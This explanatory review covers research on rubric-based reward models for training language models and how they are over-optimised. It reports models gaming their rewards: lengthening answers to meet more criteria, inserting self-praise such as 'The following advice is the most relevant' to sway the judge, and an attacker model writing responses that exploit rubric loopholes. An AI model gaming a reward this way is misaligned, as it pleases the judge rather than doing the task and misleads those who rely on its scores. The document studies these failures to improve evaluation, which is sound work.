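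These repairs cut the exploit rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement fell from 0.531 to 0.519. Ignoring agreement lowered the rate further, to 29.9%, with agreement at 0.488. The judge's accuracy on ordinary pairs barely changed in either case, so comparing the lists by held-out accuracy alone would not have shown that the repairs had any effect.

The exact rates are uncertain because three people who checked 42 high-scoring responses rejected 6 of the third model's 22 exploit labels. The repaired lists also have 18 criteria instead of 20, and removing two weak ones could account for some of the improvement.

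Roy and colleagues didn't train a model on any of the lists. Their attacker reads a criterion and writes responses to exploit it, whereas a model in training can make thousands of attempts and learn from every score. They describe the exploit rate as a lower bound because a stronger attacker may find loopholes that theirs missed.

### Adding criteria as the model changes

If training produces new kinds of response, one remedy is to keep writing criteria as training continues. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) did this with the small model Qwen2.5-7B. People wrote the initial criteria for each request, about ten for an everyday request and 18 for a scientific one. A response's reward was the total weight of the criteria it met, divided by the maximum possible total.

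Fixed criteria mostly describe what a good answer contains, so they can miss new faults. Rezaei and colleagues cite models that learned to praise their own answers with remarks like "The following advice is the most relevant", which led the judge to rate the advice as relevant. In their method, OnlineRubrics, the current model and a comparison model each write eight responses to a request. Another model, o3-mini, compares the responses in pairs, describes differences that the existing criteria don't cover, and turns the important ones into new weighted criteria. The method then merges duplicates and adds about eight criteria per request before the next update.

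AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark in which a judge model compares a model's answers with those of a standard model. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the trained model won. The second column corrects for judges' preference for longer answers.

| Reward in training | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| A judge's overall score, no criteria | 42.2 | 26.9 |
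| Human-written criteria | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Same, plus a fixed list of general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 |
| Same, plus new criteria from comparison with the original model | 54.0 | 31.5 |
| Same, plus new criteria from comparison with the previous version | 55.0 | 30.4 |

The second column is more informative than the rise from 46.4% to 55.0% that Rezaei and colleagues highlight. Training on the human-written criteria raised the win rate by more than 16 points, but the whole gain disappeared after adjusting for length. The model had apparently learned to write longer answers because they meet more criteria, or at least please judges more. Adding new criteria during training gave a real but much smaller improvement of two to three points over the original model. Adding a fixed list of general criteria did almost as well.

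Gains were also small on questions with definite answers. A separate model trained on scientific requests scored 38.1% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 36.2% when trained on the human-written criteria alone. On school maths problems, the scores were 80.5% and 79.9%.

The paper includes a theorem about why more criteria should help. Suppose that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria and that the written list has some of them, with the right weights. Training then moves the model in a direction g_R instead of the ideal direction g_U, and

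‖g_U − g_R‖ ≤ √(E‖∇ log π‖²) × (total weight of the missing criteria)

The first factor on the right measures how sensitive the model's responses are to changes in its parameters. Finding a missing criterion reduces the second factor, which lowers the largest possible error.

However, the theorem covers only omissions. A new criterion that people don't care about adds its own error, and nothing in the method would catch it, because o3-mini decides which differences matter and how much. The comparisons keep the criteria up to date with the model's behaviour, but only a person's choice between the two responses could show whether the criteria still match that person's standard.

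### Stopping to ask the expert again

Ye and Benton's method does collect new expert judgements, but the expert is a stronger language model standing in for a person. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B learns to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 learns to plan experiments in AI safety research, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. In both, the model being trained also does the routine judging, because expert judgements are assumed to be scarce.

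For the stories, the loop runs as follows:

1. The expert grades a sample of the model's current stories and explains each grade.
2. The expert model reads ten of these and writes a set of criteria for the everyday judge. This happens 20 times with different samples.
3. The three sets whose scores best match the expert's on 800 other stories become the reward.
4. After every 50 training steps, the expert grades 100 new stories.
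5. If the expert's grades have fallen clearly, training stops and the loop begins again from the current model.

Ye and Benton also trained each model directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 judgements and raised the expert's grades by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. The table shows how much of that improvement other methods achieved with fewer judgements.

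| Everyday judge | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Given the expert's grading prompt only | 8% | 39% |
| Given written criteria, revised during training | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Fine-tuned on the expert's judgements | 80% to 100% | 100% |

On stories, using the criteria raised the improvement from about 3 points to about 14 and required 50 times fewer expert judgements than direct training. On research plans, the criteria didn't beat the plain prompt. Ye and Benton suggest that a more capable judge may benefit less from explicit guidance.

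Nearly all of the benefit came from the first revision. Later sets of criteria matched the expert less well, and the model soon over-optimised against them too. This may be because the remaining responses all score well, so the differences between them are subtler and harder to put into a short set of instructions.

Using fifty times fewer expert judgements still meant using about 3,000. Writing a criteria set took only ten, and most of the rest went to choosing between sets and checking for over-optimisation. Ye and Benton found that accurately measuring how well the judge matches the expert takes on the order of 1,000 samples. A few dozen judgements may be enough to draft criteria for training, but they are too few to tell when the criteria have stopped working. Showing the expert the stories on which judge and expert disagreed most led to no better criteria than showing a random sample.

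Fine-tuning the judge worked better but usually needed more data. A judge trained only on the expert's scores failed within 200 steps each time, even after an update, while one trained only on the expert's written comments did as well as one trained on both. This is another reason to ask people for a sentence with each choice, though a language model's comments are likely to be longer and more consistent than a busy annotator's.

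The 100% in the table may not represent the best possible writing, because training could exploit the expert's judgments too. Ye and Benton trained directly on the expert's scores and had to decide by hand when to stop, because the model's outputs lost their variety when training went on too long.

### Fitting criteria to expert writing

A judge may also favour the wrong text before training begins. In *on slop 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a judge picked the best of several versions of a paragraph, and the writer thought the winner was worse than the original. In a blind ranking, the writer preferred human text to a model's rewrite in 90% of cases, while the judge preferred the human text in 5%.

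Reversing such a judge probably wouldn't fix it, though one could do this with GPT-4o and the reversed labels. According to the post, picking the lowest-scoring of many versions isn't the opposite of picking the highest. A judge that wrongly prefers polished text to good text may still correctly rank gibberish below both, so a model trained for low scores would probably learn to write gibberish.

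Researchers at Meta tried to correct the judge by fitting its criteria to expert writing. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a way to improve how research agents communicate, and Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) describes the experiments that Meta published in September. The researchers removed a section, such as the introduction, from a published computer science paper and had a model write a replacement of similar length. Judges without criteria preferred the replacement to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged. With criteria that GPT-5.6 had written for each task, the replacement scored higher every time. Those criteria rewarded breadth and fluency and penalized deliberate omissions.

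Meta's method revises the instructions for writing criteria until the experts' sections score higher than the model's. It then trains a writer model on the resulting criteria, looks for weaknesses in the improved model and repeats the process. A preliminary run used 52 sections, about as many examples as Inverse Constitutional AI learned from. On held-out papers, the experts' sections initially scored an average of 4.2 points lower than the model's. After seven rounds, they scored an average of 2.76 points higher.

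Nobody compared the two texts in these preference pairs. The researchers assumed that the published section was better, so any regular difference between the two sources will look like a preference, as with the 30 pairs that Mistral always won. A judge could recognise human writing because it leaves out unnecessary background, which is a strength, or because it forgets to define a term, which is a flaw. A model trained on such criteria might learn to write well, or only to seem less like a model.

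After training, Qwen3.5-27B scored 9.60 on the least favourable of three sets of learned criteria, where the human text scores 10. On Wikipedia articles it improved only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9 without this training. Since the researchers chose the criteria to favour human text, even 9.60 is weak evidence that the model's writing is nearly as good as the human text.

In 38 blind comparisons, human readers usually preferred the trained model's text to the untrained model's. The researchers, judging sections for their own papers, did so 16 times out of 18, and readers of short stories did so 19 times out of 20. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the 95% interval for 16 out of 18 runs from 67% to 97%. Novaknown reports that one of the researchers, Jason Weston, claimed to have "solved the AI slop problem", but no reader compared the trained model's text with an expert's.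 For the paper sections, the researchers couldn't have made that comparison blind, because they would recognise their own writing. Other researchers in the same field could, if they hadn't read the papers.
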